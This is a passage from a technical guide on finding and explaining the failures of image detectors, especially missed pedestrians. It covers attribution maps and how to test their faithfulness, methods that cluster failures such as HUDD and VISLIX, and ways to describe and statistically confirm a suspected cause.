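Checking only where a channel is active would be simpler, but it would overestimate how much the network relies on context, because a channel responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs, whether or not the network uses it for the box in question. For example, one channel in YOLOv6 responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. In a photograph of several giraffes, it is active on all of them, so for any one giraffe's box, this method would count the skin of the others as context the network relied on. The same would happen in a street with many pedestrians for a channel that responds to legs.

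To measure the error, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of objects with noise or plain colours and recorded how much each channel's relevance changed. Context scores based on activation differed from this measurement by 0.40 (root mean square), and those based on L-CRP differed by 0.17. The comparison is somewhat biased towards L-CRP because the measurement also relies on relevance. The frisbee that disappeared is more independent evidence, but it is a single case.

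L-CRP takes seconds per image, but interpreting its results takes longer. For YOLOv6, even the LRP variant that needed the fewest channels took 17.8% of them to account for 80% of the attribution. In a layer with 512 channels, an engineer would have to interpret about 90.

### How maps can mislead, and how to test them

An attribution map can look convincing without reflecting what the network learned. If it traces the outlines of people, for instance, the method might be acting much like an edge detector. Sarpong and Commey describe a test from 2018 in which researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't explain the trained network. Guided backpropagation, a once popular gradient method, failed this test. Plain gradients passed, as did D-RISE, whose maps became unintelligible. Results for Grad-CAM were mixed. In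 a related test, researchers train the network on shuffled labels. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Maps also depend on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the part of the image that a method treats as absent. D-RISE turns hidden areas black. If a person appears as a dark silhouette in front of a low sun, blackening the body changes few pixels, but blackening the bright sky around it removes the outline. The map could therefore highlight the sky, and the developers could wrongly conclude that the detector relies on context rather than on the person's shape. According to Sarpong and Commey, a black baseline is almost always wrong for images, and a blurred or average image is more appropriate. For the low-sun misses, the developers could compute each map with two baselines and trust only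 what appears in both.

A faithful map highlights what the network relied on, which may not be the object itself. If a network uses dogs to recognise frisbees, the map has to highlight the dog. A map can also highlight the object without being faithful. In an example from *Less is More*, one method's map picked out a clownfish, but showing the network those regions did not raise its score. Another method's map also included some of the background, and the network could recognise the fish from those regions.

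Deletion and insertion tests check a map against the network's behaviour. In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels from the most to the least important and record the score. The result is the area under the curve, and a lower area is better. Here is an invented example:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
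| In random order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |

The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues applied both tests to YOLOv3, using their similarity measure as the score. They also checked whether the map's highest value lay on the object.

| Method | Highest value on the object | Deletion | Insertion |
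|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 52% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 42% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 85% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE did best on all three measures, but its lead over plain gradients in the deletion test was tiny. The deletion and insertion tests can also rank methods differently. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that maps made by altering image regions did best on deletion, while broad maps tended to score better on insertion. A gradient method was the fastest and most stable.

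A deeper weakness of both tests is that an image with a quarter of its pixels missing resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels were important. Researchers can retrain the network on images with the pixels removed and see whether it still performs worse, but this takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises another concern, pathway rerouting, in which a partial image can produce the right score through different internal computations from those for the full image. To check for this, it optimises maps directly for the insertion test and then examines the network's hidden layers.

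For detectors, the area also depends on the original score. If every score in the map's row above were a third as high, the area would drop from 0.21 to 0.07, although the map would be no better. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a small YOLOv8 detector on PIE and JAAD, two sets of driving videos with pedestrians, and found that deletion results depended on how strongly the detector had responded. Among equally strong detections, the faithfulness of D-RISE still differed between the two datasets. The paper concludes that developers should validate maps separately for each domain in which the system will operate. The deletion test is also almost useless for a missed pedestrian, whose score is already close to zero.

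The most direct test of an attribution map is to train the network to rely on a known cue and check whether the map highlights it. Petsiuk and colleagues added a coloured dot to a corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in COCO and trained YOLOv3 on the result. On unaltered images, the average precision for these two classes was 11% and 13% lower than before, which suggests that the detector relied on the dots. When a dot on an empty background caused a false hydrant detection, the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The invented detector's developers could run a similar test with stop signs or crossings. However, a compact, brightly coloured dot is easier to locate than low contrast spread across a whole silhouette.

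### What to report with a map

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist of what a study should report with its attributions. It is not an agreed standard. The right-hand column shows what the invented detector's developers might enter for a D-RISE map of one low-sun miss.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Network and explained output | Detector version; similarity to the annotated pedestrian box |
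| Units and display | Masks of 16 by 16 cells; same colour scale for all maps |
| Baseline | Blurred image, repeated with the average colour |
| Meaning of "absent" | Each cell hidden with a probability of 50% |
| Sampling design | Independent masks, shifted at random |
| Mathematical guarantees | Values need not add up to the detector's score |
| Approximation and randomness | 5,000 masks; random seeds; variation between three runs |
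| Randomisation tests | Map after replacing the weights with random numbers |
| Faithfulness and stability | Insertion and deletion on similar detected pedestrians; change after slight noise |
| Known weaknesses | Masked images unlike the training data; possible overlap with a neighbour's box |

The checklist covers attribution methods in general and does not include the detection's original score. Developers who work with detectors should add this score, because deletion results for a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.9 and one detected with a score of 0.3 are not comparable without it.

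## Combining latent analysis and attribution in one pipeline

The developers of the hypothetical detector can now group their 300 misses by embedding and compute an attribution map for each, but 300 maps are too many to interpret one by one.

A pipeline can apply latent analysis and attribution in either order. Clustering the attribution maps groups failures in which the network relied on similar evidence, even if the images look different. The pipeline can instead cluster the embeddings, which groups images that look alike, and then use the attribution maps of a few images from each group to help explain why the network failed on them.

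### Clustering the maps

Clustering attribution maps goes back to spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They used LRP to compute a relevance map for every image of a class, shrank the maps to a common size, and linked each map to the most similar ones to form a graph. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups with few links between them. If the graph had four completely separate parts, its Laplacian matrix would have exactly four zero eigenvalues. Real data give a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, and the number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.

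SpRAy was applied to an older type of image classifier that recognised horses well. In some of the groups it found, the relevance lay on a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. Pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier recognise a horse.

SpRAy analyses all images of a class, so it can reveal correct answers given for the wrong reason, such as those for the horse images, which a list of misses would not include. For a safety analysis, developers usually start from the failures, as the next method does.

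### How HUDD groups failures

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues published HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) in 2021. It clusters relevance maps from inside the network instead of maps of the pixels. Attaoui and colleagues, from the same research group, describe how it works:

1. **Compute the maps.** For each failing image, HUDD runs LRP and stores the relevance of every unit in every layer. For a convolutional layer, the result is a table with one row per position and one column per channel. The eighth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, gives a table of 169 by 256 values, and the tenth gives a list of 4,096.
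2. **Rescale them.** The values have different ranges in different layers, so HUDD converts them to a common range.
3. **Measure distances.** Within each layer, the distance between images a and b is

   d(a, b) = √( Σ (Hₐ[i, j] − H_b[i, j])² )

   where H[i, j] is the relevance at position i in channel j.
4. **Cluster each layer separately.** Every image starts as its own group. The algorithm repeatedly merges two groups, choosing the pair that keeps the groups as compact as possible.
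5. **Choose the number of groups and the layer.** HUDD stops merging where the groups would begin to lose compactness quickly. It then keeps the layer with the most compact groups.
6. **Inspect the groups.** An engineer looks at a few images from each group and decides what they have in common.

Suppose a layer of the invented detector had only three units, with these relevance values for three missed pedestrians:

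| Pedestrian | Legs | Stripes | Bright sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The distance between A and B is 0.14, while C is 1.07 from A and 0.93 from B. HUDD would merge A and B first because the stripes dominated in both cases, regardless of what the two people looked like.

The engineer's inspection also begins the safety analysis. In a network that monitors car seats, one group might show child seats with a bag in them. Attaoui and colleagues point out that such errors might be common but would cause false alarms, not hazards. A group of misread gaze directions could be more serious, because the system might not detect that the driver has stopped watching the road. HUDD also helps select images for retraining.

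The choice of layer is less neutral than it looks. The score that HUDD minimises is

score = (1/K) · Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) · dⱼ

where K is the number of groups, n is the number of images, nⱼ is the number in group j, and dⱼ is the average distance between two images in that group. The shares nⱼ/n already add up to one, so the sum is an average distance, and dividing it by K rewards layers that split into many groups. A layer with 20 groups and an average distance of 10 would score 0.5 and beat a layer with 10 groups and an average distance of 6, which scores 0.6. Layer size matters too. If the relevance values of two images typically differ by 0.1, the distance is 20.8 in AlexNet's eighth layer and 6.4 in its tenth, simply because the eighth has more values. HUDD therefore seems to favour small layers, whether or not their groups are easier to explain.

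Street scenes raise two further problems. The first is that HUDD compares relevance maps position by position. This suits camera images of a driver's face, where the eyes are always in about the same place, but pedestrians can be anywhere in the frame. The developers would have to crop and align the pedestrians first, or add up each channel's relevance over all positions. The second is that LRP needs an output to start from, and there is none when the network misses a pedestrian completely.

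### Ninety-nine pipelines

HUDD and SAFE, the group's method based on embeddings, each combine a source of features with a clustering algorithm, and these parts are interchangeable. Attaoui and colleagues therefore tested 99 combinations. They had eleven sources of features:

- four networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception)
- the same four after fine-tuning, which means further training on images from the task at hand
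- an autoencoder trained on the tested network's own training images
- LRP maps of the pixels
- LRP maps of the internal layer that HUDD selects

The 99 combinations pair each source with PCA, UMAP or no dimensionality reduction, and with K-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN. They exclude the original HUDD's hierarchical clustering because it did much worse than these three clustering methods in a preliminary test on one network.

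The pipelines had to explain the failures of six networks:

| Task | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's gaze direction | 132,630 | 96% |
| Driver's eyes open or closed | 4,232 | 88% |
| Driver's head position | 2,825 | 44% |
| Children left alone on the rear seat | 3,427 | 74% |
| Steering angle | 45,406 | 84% |
| Positions of other cars | 4,996 | 91% |

The first four tasks concern the inside of the car and use computer-generated images. All six networks are small or dated by current standards. Only the last has to find several objects in a street scene, and for that network the researchers counted a whole frame as a failure if at least one car was placed more than 10 pixels from its true position. By that rule, a frame in which the network misses a car completely apparently does not count as a failure.

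Attaoui and colleagues planted the causes by altering images that the networks had handled correctly. All six networks received images that were noisy, blurred, darkened, or shrunk inside a black border. For head position, the researchers also drew masks, sunglasses, eyeglasses or a hand on the faces. For the rear seat, they added objects that were new to the network, such as a washing machine. There were 29 planted causes, with 20 to 90 altered images for each. Every set also contained some unaltered images on which the network had failed, as a real list of failures would.

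The researchers counted a planted cause as covered if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in some group. They left out groups without any altered images, since nobody knew the causes of those failures. The table shows averages over the six networks.

| Features | Reduction and clustering | Purity | Cause coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% |
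| Inception-V3 | UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% |
| Xception | UMAP, DBSCAN | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | PCA, DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% |
| HUDD's internal maps | UMAP, DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder | UMAP, DBSCAN | 62.9% | 54.6% |
| LRP maps of the pixels | UMAP, DBSCAN | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | UMAP, DBSCAN | 40.4% | 16.7% |

Four different ImageNet networks did well with the same dimensionality reduction and clustering methods, so the choice of network seems to matter less than the rest of the pipeline. VGG-16 with PCA and DBSCAN is essentially SAFE. Replacing PCA with UMAP raised its purity by less than 7 points but raised its cause coverage from 54.6% to 96.7%. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to the clearer gaps UMAP leaves between groups.

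Fine-tuning did the most harm. The fine-tuned pipelines reached an average purity of only 25% to 45%, compared with about 18% for large groups drawn at random. The researchers had fine-tuned the networks on ordinary test images without planted causes. They suspect that the networks learned to separate the task's classes and lost the general features that distinguish blurred images from dark ones. A team could run into the same problem if it adapts an embedding network to images of its own streets and then uses it to look for conditions missing from its data.

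### The cost of pure groups

The VGG-16 pipeline covered 28 of the 29 planted causes, but it needed 174 groups, or about six per cause. An engineer examining them would recognise "blurred image" repeatedly. K-means with the better features produced only 18 to 24 groups, too few for each cause to have its own.

Attaoui and colleagues estimate that inspecting the 174 groups instead of every altered image saves 91% of the effort. This estimate assumes that viewing a whole group as a short animation takes no longer than viewing one image. An engineer who looked at five images from each group would view up to 870 of the 1,990 images, and the saving could be as low as 56%. Most groups were small, however, with three-quarters containing 13 images or fewer across all experiments with this pipeline.

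These results come from sets in which every planted cause was equally common. The researchers then built 60 sets in which the number of images per cause varied at random, and called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of a set's images.

| Pipeline | Purity, frequent | Purity, infrequent | Coverage, frequent | Coverage, infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 94% | 100% | 85% |
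| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 87% | 98% | 71% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 96% | 70% | 87% | 46% |

This is why Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16, although ResNet-50 had slightly higher purity and Inception-V3 had higher coverage when all causes were equally common. With VGG-16, coverage stayed above 90% for causes that accounted for between 5% and 20% of the images, but no pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%.

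The 5% limit is 15 of the 300 misses in the discovery half. Low sun might explain 36 misses, which is well above the limit. A cause behind ten misses would probably be indistinguishable from noise or end up in another cause's group, and finding it would need a targeted search with generated images or new recordings.

### Why the attribution maps did worse

None of the 18 pipelines based on attribution maps exceeded an average purity of 63.1%. Attaoui and colleagues put this down to the kind of failure cause they had planted. Noise, blur, darkness and shrinking affect the whole image, whereas a map highlights the particular pixels or units that drove the output. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has one on the eyes, their maps may differ and the images may be put in different groups, even though blur caused both failures.

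The test strongly favoured embeddings because 24 of the 29 planted causes affected the whole image. Only the masks, glasses, hands and unfamiliar objects were confined to one part of the image, where an attribution map might be expected to help.

However, this explanation does not account for every result. Half of the causes planted for the head-position network were local, yet HUDD's maps with UMAP and DBSCAN reached a purity of 68.3% there, about the same as the 69.6% for gaze direction, where every cause was global. The head-position network also had twice as many causes to separate, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and a fair test would plant only local causes.

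For the three driver-monitoring networks, the same pipeline's purity on planted causes is 99% in a later summary but ranges from 58.7% to 69.6% in the detailed results, and this discrepancy is unexplained. If the summary is right, the maps were nearly as good as the embeddings.

### Failures that nobody planted

Attaoui and colleagues also ran all the pipelines on natural failures of the three driver-monitoring networks. As in their test of SAFE, they took the probable causes, such as a gaze direction close to a class border, from the simulator's settings.

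| Pipeline | Purity | Cause coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HUDD's maps, UMAP, DBSCAN | 92% | 91% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 87% | 100% |
| LRP maps of the pixels, UMAP, DBSCAN | 86% | 70% |

Here HUDD's maps had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines. This makes sense if natural failures depend more on how the network processes an image than on any striking feature of the image. For example, two eyes that look in almost the same direction can lie on opposite sides of a class border. VGG-16 would extract similar features from them, but the tested network may have used different units for each.

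The figures are less impressive than they seem, because large groups of failures drawn at random would have a purity of about 55%, averaged over the three networks. The same cause accounted for 279 of the open-or-closed-eyes network's 283 failures, so almost any group of them would be nearly pure. The most common cause accounted for 50% of the failures in head position and 16% in gaze direction. The rule for coverage was also looser than for planted causes, since a group counted as covering its most common cause even without a majority.

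A 5-point lead on three networks is weak evidence that clustering attribution maps works better for natural failures, and the maps also missed some causes that VGG-16 covered. Attaoui and colleagues prefer VGG-16 because overlooking an unsafe situation is worse than sorting through a mixed group. On this evidence, attribution is not the best tool for forming the groups. It may still be useful as a second check, particularly when a group of similar-looking failures has no obvious cause.

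### Using maps to interpret the groups

The other design computes maps only after clustering the embeddings. For the region with 40 misses, the invented detector's developers could compute D-RISE maps for five missed pedestrians and five similar ones that it detected. If the maps were nearly flat only for the missed pedestrians, that would suggest that the detector lacks features for dark silhouettes, while equally strong maps for both groups would suggest that the failure arises at a later step.

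Comparing misses with successes from the same region matters because all ten people stand in front of a similar background. Anything unusual about that background affects both sets of maps, so a difference between the sets is more likely to be related to the misses.

This design also needs fewer maps. If the 300 misses formed 20 groups, making five maps for each group would take about two hours at the speed Petsiuk and colleagues measured for YOLOv3, compared with about six hours for all the misses. The saving is only worthwhile if the groups are reasonably pure. In a group with 90% purity, five random images will all share the main cause 59% of the time. At 60% purity, they will do so only 8% of the time, and the maps are likely to be inconsistent.

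Maps still require interpretation. Yan and colleagues argue for explaining groups in words instead, because interpreting maps takes expertise, people can easily see in them what they already believe, and reading them one image at a time does not scale.

### VISLIX, a complete workflow for detectors

VISLIX, developed largely at Bosch, covers the whole analysis from a detector's errors to an engineer's conclusion, but uses no attribution maps. Yan and colleagues use BLIP-2, a network trained on images and text, to compute an embedding of each missed object, false alarm and correct detection, together with its surroundings. They average over three slightly different crops so that the embedding depends less on the exact box. They then reduce the number of dimensions with UMAP and group the misses and false alarms with HDBSCAN. The number of dimensions seems to matter little, since they tried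 values between 2 and 10 and found no significant differences between the resulting groups.

Two language models then generate the explanations. LLaVA, which can process images, answers fixed questions about each error, such as what the box contains, what the weather is like and whether something hides the object. GPT-3.5 receives only these answers as text, generates up to ten follow-up questions, and then writes a short account of the most likely reason for the error. To describe a whole group, GPT-3.5 summarises the individual accounts, leaving out those least like the others because they tend to contain invented details.

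The engineer explores the groups on a map of the latent space. They can open a group, correct its description, draw around an area to create a new group, or search for a condition by describing it in words.

Six practitioners who develop driver-assistance or automated driving systems tested VISLIX for the first time. After a ten-minute introduction, they explored it for half an hour while thinking aloud. The detectors were versions of Fast R-CNN, a 2015 design, trained to find cars, people, dogs or chairs in PASCAL. PASCAL is a set of everyday photographs, so the study did not test VISLIX on driving data.

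For the car detector, VISLIX sorted 395 errors into 13 groups. One group came from airports, where the detector mistook aeroplanes and trucks for cars, and another involved buses. In a group with motorcycles, only 12% of the detector's boxes were correct. The experts also found errors in the labels, and one said of the airport images, "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not."

Letting the engineer intervene proved useful with the person detector. One expert noticed a dense area that the algorithm had not recognised as a group, so it was missing from the finished list of groups. The area contained people with horses, and the detector's precision there was 32%.

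The search function is less reliable for testing a hypothesis. One expert suspected that snow caused problems and searched for cars in snowy weather. VISLIX returned five false alarms and eight misses, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections in the group. More importantly, the search looks through the errors first and then adds correct detections that lie close to them in latent space. Snowy scenes that the detector handled well may therefore be left out of these figures, so almost any condition could look dangerous. To find out whether snow matters, the expert would need the recall on all cars in snow.

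The experts agreed with 65% of the explanations they rated, were neutral about 21% and disagreed with 14%. Two experts found the explanations superficial. In one group, the detector had probably found only part of a dog or had trouble with towels and pillows in front of the dog, but according to the explanation, it had mistaken them for parts of the dog. The language models also handled tiny objects poorly, even when the prompt included their size. This would be a serious limitation when explaining failures involving distant pedestrians.

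LLaVA and GPT-3.5 are no longer the best models available, and Yan and colleagues designed VISLIX so that they can be replaced. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a language model that receives an image and the position of a box has no information about the detector's internal computation, so it can only suggest what might plausibly cause a detector to fail. An expert who agrees is also judging the image without seeing that computation. An attribution map does depend on the network under test, so the two kinds of explanation could complement each other. For example, if the text attributes an error to a pillow but the map shows that hiding the pillow makes no difference, the text's explanation is doubtful.

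### Weighting embeddings by attribution

AttributionScanner, a 2025 method whose developers include several members of the VISLIX team, combines both kinds of evidence before clustering by weighting an image's embedding with an attribution map, so the parts the network relied on count for more. Yan and colleagues compared it with VISLIX on a classifier that separates land birds from water birds. The classifier was right on 85.7% of 1,199 images.

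AttributionScanner produced seven groups in which accuracy was below 70%. In six of them, the classifier mistook land birds for water birds because there was water in the background. Each group contained a mixture of species. VISLIX produced five such groups, most of them tied to particular species or surroundings. In one, the classifier mistook gadwalls and mallards for land birds. Another contained towhees, land birds that the dataset's annotators had mislabelled as water birds.

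The two sets of groups hardly overlapped, which supports using both kinds of evidence. However, the comparison covers a single dataset with a well-known background bias and comes from people involved in both tools. For the invented detector, attribution-weighted embeddings might group people missed for lack of a zebra crossing, whatever they are wearing. Ordinary embeddings might be better at grouping people in dark clothing.

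### What each design needs

A sensible pipeline for the invented detector would first cluster embeddings from a general network with UMAP and DBSCAN, then compute attribution maps for a few misses and successes in each group, and cluster those maps only for groups that are still hard to explain. Generated text can help an engineer decide which groups to inspect first.

The table compares what the four designs require for the 300 misses. The time for VISLIX is based on its car and person detectors, where writing the explanations took about 18 seconds per error on one older graphics card. The time for D-RISE assumes 20 groups. All four designs need labels to establish which pedestrians the detector missed.

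| Design | Further labels | Access to the network | Computing time | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster the maps (HUDD) | None | Weights and activations in every layer | One backward pass per miss, then 44,850 distances between maps for each layer | A few images per group |
| Cluster embeddings from a separate network | None | Outputs only | Probably minutes | A few images per group, with several groups for the same cause |
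| Cluster embeddings, then compute D-RISE maps for five misses per group | Correct detections, for comparison | Outputs, including those for masked images | 2 to 5 hours, plus the same again for five successes per group | Images and maps for each group, and experience in reading maps |
| Cluster embeddings, then generate text (VISLIX) | Correct detections and false alarms, for precision and recall | Outputs only | About 1.5 hours | Half an hour of exploration in the study, plus time to check the explanations |

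## Describing, confirming and repairing a suspected cause

A failure group is only a set of similar images. To act on it, the developers have to say what the images have in common, check that this feature makes the detector fail, and change the training data or the network. Suppose one of the 20 groups in the discovery half contains 12 misses, and 10 of them show someone pushing a pushchair. "People with pushchairs" is an obvious description, but the detector may have missed these people for another reason, or it may miss people with pushchairs no more often than anyone else.

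### Putting a group into words

In the simplest approach, an engineer looks at some of the images and writes down what they have in common. This is slow when there are many groups, and people tend to notice what they already expect.

Tags are an automatic alternative. PRIME (Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) tags the images with a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text), then examines how the tested network performs when certain combinations of tags are present or absent. The number of combinations grows quickly. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar method, HiBug2, on a benchmark of detector errors and obtained 3,666 candidate groups, 2,770 of them defined by three tags. Tags also lose relations between objects. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't show that a person is standing in front of the bicycle, although that may be why the detector fails.

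Whole sentences can express such relations. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, start from a prepared list of sentences such as "an image taken at night". They use Open-CLIP, which places images and sentences in the same latent space, so that a sentence lies near the images it describes. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the images into hard and easy ones, using the tested network's confidence or, if there are labels, its accuracy.
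2. Cluster the hard and the easy images separately.
3. Pair each hard cluster with the easy cluster closest to it.
4. Keep the sentences that describe the hard cluster but not its easy neighbour.

In one variant, a sentence's score is its similarity to the hard cluster minus its similarity to the easy one. If "in rainy weather" has similarities of 0.28 and 0.20, it scores 0.08. If "at night" has similarities of 0.29 and 0.28, it scores only 0.01, although it describes the hard images slightly better. The subtraction is meant to remove what the two clusters have in common, such as showing streets.

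Comparing hard clusters with easy ones can also remove a real cause. Csurka and colleagues applied the method to a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, whose images show clear daylight, and tested on ACDC, a set of street scenes in varied weather and light. The network performed worse at night, but the easy clusters closest to the night-time failures also contained night images, so the methods that compare clusters did not select "at night". Taking the sentences most similar to each hard cluster, without the comparison, did find it.

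### A five-step method from September 2026

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, generate the description instead of choosing it from a list:

1. Run the classifier on a set of test images and record which ones it gets right.
2. Compute an embedding of each image with a vision-language model.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the image's class. If an embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a surroundings part, this leaves mostly the surroundings.
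4. Reduce the number of dimensions with UMAP and cluster the results with HDBSCAN.
5. Show a collage of ten images from each cluster to a language model that can process images, and ask for five words that describe what they share.

The method was tested on photographs of dog breeds and on military vehicles, not on road scenes. For the dogs, the words were mostly accurate. In a manual check, the most important words matched between 79% and 100% of the images in a cluster. However, 469 of the 887 images (53%) were not assigned to any cluster. The classifier got 9% of these wrong, and those errors, about half of its total, received no description.

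Alblas and colleagues then planted causes of failure by adding motion blur, artificial snow or rain, black bars, or a large blacked-out area to each image. Accuracy dropped from 90% to 38%. The method sorted the images into three clusters. One combined snow and rain, and another combined blur and the blacked-out area. The method's description of this second cluster correctly included "cropped" and "blur", but also included "indoor", which did not consistently apply.

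The military images are closer to what a car records, because many of them came from video. One dataset had 289 images from three videos, and the clusters largely followed the videos. On the video with the poorest picture quality, the classifier's accuracy was only 45%, but the words assigned to the corresponding cluster, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", don't mention the poor quality. Developers who cluster pedestrians from a few long drives could likewise get one group per drive. Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting each video's average embedding instead of each class's, but have not tested this.

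### Concepts and simulator settings

As with VISLIX, a language model that describes a collage has no access to the tested network's computation. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from those predictions alone. Such a bird classifier might predict "medium size" and "lake in the background" before it answers "water bird". Changing one predicted concept and rerunning the last stage shows how much the answer depends on that concept.

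CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts with the most influence on the wrong answers. For concept i, with predicted probability cᵢ, the influence is

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · D(answer if cᵢ = 0, original answer) + cᵢ · D(answer if cᵢ = 1, original answer)

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the class probabilities move. The method then groups the failures by their predictions for the most influential concepts. Finally, it changes each concept again and describes a group by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

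In one group, the classifier mistook land birds for water birds. The description pointed to a wrong prediction of "medium size", a concept that applies to water birds in about 94% of cases in this dataset. A description based only on the pictures would probably have pointed to the water in the background instead.

The method can also separate two types of failure that need different repairs. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, one group of failures arose because the network misread a 3 as a 2, so it needs more varied images of the digit 3. In another group, the network recognised both digits but gave the wrong sum because that combination was rare in training, so it needs more examples of the combination.

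CB-SLICE requires a network with a concept bottleneck and a list of concepts that covers the real causes. Detectors in cars generally don't have a concept bottleneck. Developers could train a concept bottleneck model alongside their detector, but strictly speaking, the explanations would apply only to that model.

Simulator settings can also describe a suspected cause. Fahmy and colleagues, who developed HUDD, built SEDE for networks that monitor people inside a car. It searches for simulator settings that produce images similar to the photographs on which the network fails, then learns rules about those settings, for instance that the head is turned beyond a certain angle. Such a rule is precise, and the simulator can use it to generate more images of the same kind. But a rule can only include what the simulator represents, so it can't include pushchairs if nobody has modelled them.

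### A description can fit without explaining anything

All these descriptions start from failures, so they can mislead in the same way as the group of people with umbrellas. If the discovery half contains 167 people with pushchairs, the 10 misses are just the usual 6% miss rate, and the description fits most of the group without explaining the misses.

Csurka and colleagues guarded against this in their evaluation. They counted a sentence as describing a weakness only if the network's average performance on all images that fit the sentence was below its overall average by at least a set margin, which they chose to be a fifth of a standard deviation. The table shows which sentences passed on three sets of street scenes.

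| An image... | WildDash 2 | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| of a tunnel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| in foggy weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| in rainy weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| in snowy weather | Yes | No | No |
| with shadows on the road | No | No | Yes |

On ACDC, the methods often chose "fog" and "rain". The images in those clusters did show fog and rain, but both descriptions narrowly failed the test because the network's performance in these conditions was not far enough below average. A smaller required margin might have reversed the result. When much of a dataset shows bad weather, the average is already low, so fog can fail the test even if the network handles it worse than sunshine. It would make sense to compare each condition with a fixed reference, such as clear daylight, as well as with the average.

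The bird classifier is another example, since the background contributes to its errors but is not enough to cause one by itself. Konforti and colleagues report that their network correctly classified about 80% of land birds in front of water, even though such images are a well-known weakness.

### Testing every input that fits

The remedy is to apply the description to the whole test set, including the images the network handled correctly. Few datasets label pushchairs, so a person or an automated tool has to check every image for them.

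*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that automates this step for text. The developer enters a criterion such as "Muslim". A language model turns it into a yes-or-no question, and a smaller, cheaper model answers the question for every text in the dataset. The developer can then measure the tested model's accuracy on the matching texts. Sorting 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

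In four datasets with 26 known categories, the tested models performed significantly worse than average on seven categories. SemSlicer's selections revealed all seven, but also falsely indicated a weakness in an eighth. This false positive shows how sorting errors can make a model appear weaker on a category than it is. The tested model's accuracy was 70.6% on the texts that really belonged to the category, but 63.8% on the texts that SemSlicer had selected.

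SemSlicer was least accurate on the dataset with the rarest categories, and rare conditions are often the ones that matter in driving. Suppose the held-out half contains 150 people with pushchairs and the detector misses 18 of them, or 12%. If a vision-language model correctly labels all 150 but also wrongly labels 5% of the other 4,830 pedestrians as having pushchairs, it adds about 240 people, of whom the detector misses about 14. The measured miss rate then drops to 32 in 392, or 8%, which is close to the rate of about 6% for people without pushchairs. A person should therefore check the selected images, at least when the condition is rare.

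### Allowing for chance and for many tests

Assume that the developers have checked the selection, and that the numbers are right: 150 pedestrians in the held-out half fit the description, and the detector missed 18 of them. At the overall miss rate of 6%, they would expect nine. The probability of at least 18 misses by chance is

p = Σ C(150, k) · 0.06ᵏ · 0.94¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 18 to 150

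which is about 0.004. This looks convincing, since the usual limit is 0.05. But the developers are testing 20 groups. If none of the 20 descriptions had anything to do with the failures, and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would fall below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The p-value for the pushchair group is slightly above this. The group may still be a real weakness, but 150 people are too few to establish it. With 36 misses among 300 people, the miss rate would be the same, but p would be about 0.00007, well below the limit. The developers should preferably collect 300 new examples, because adding 150 to those already tested would give a second chance to a result that narrowly failed.

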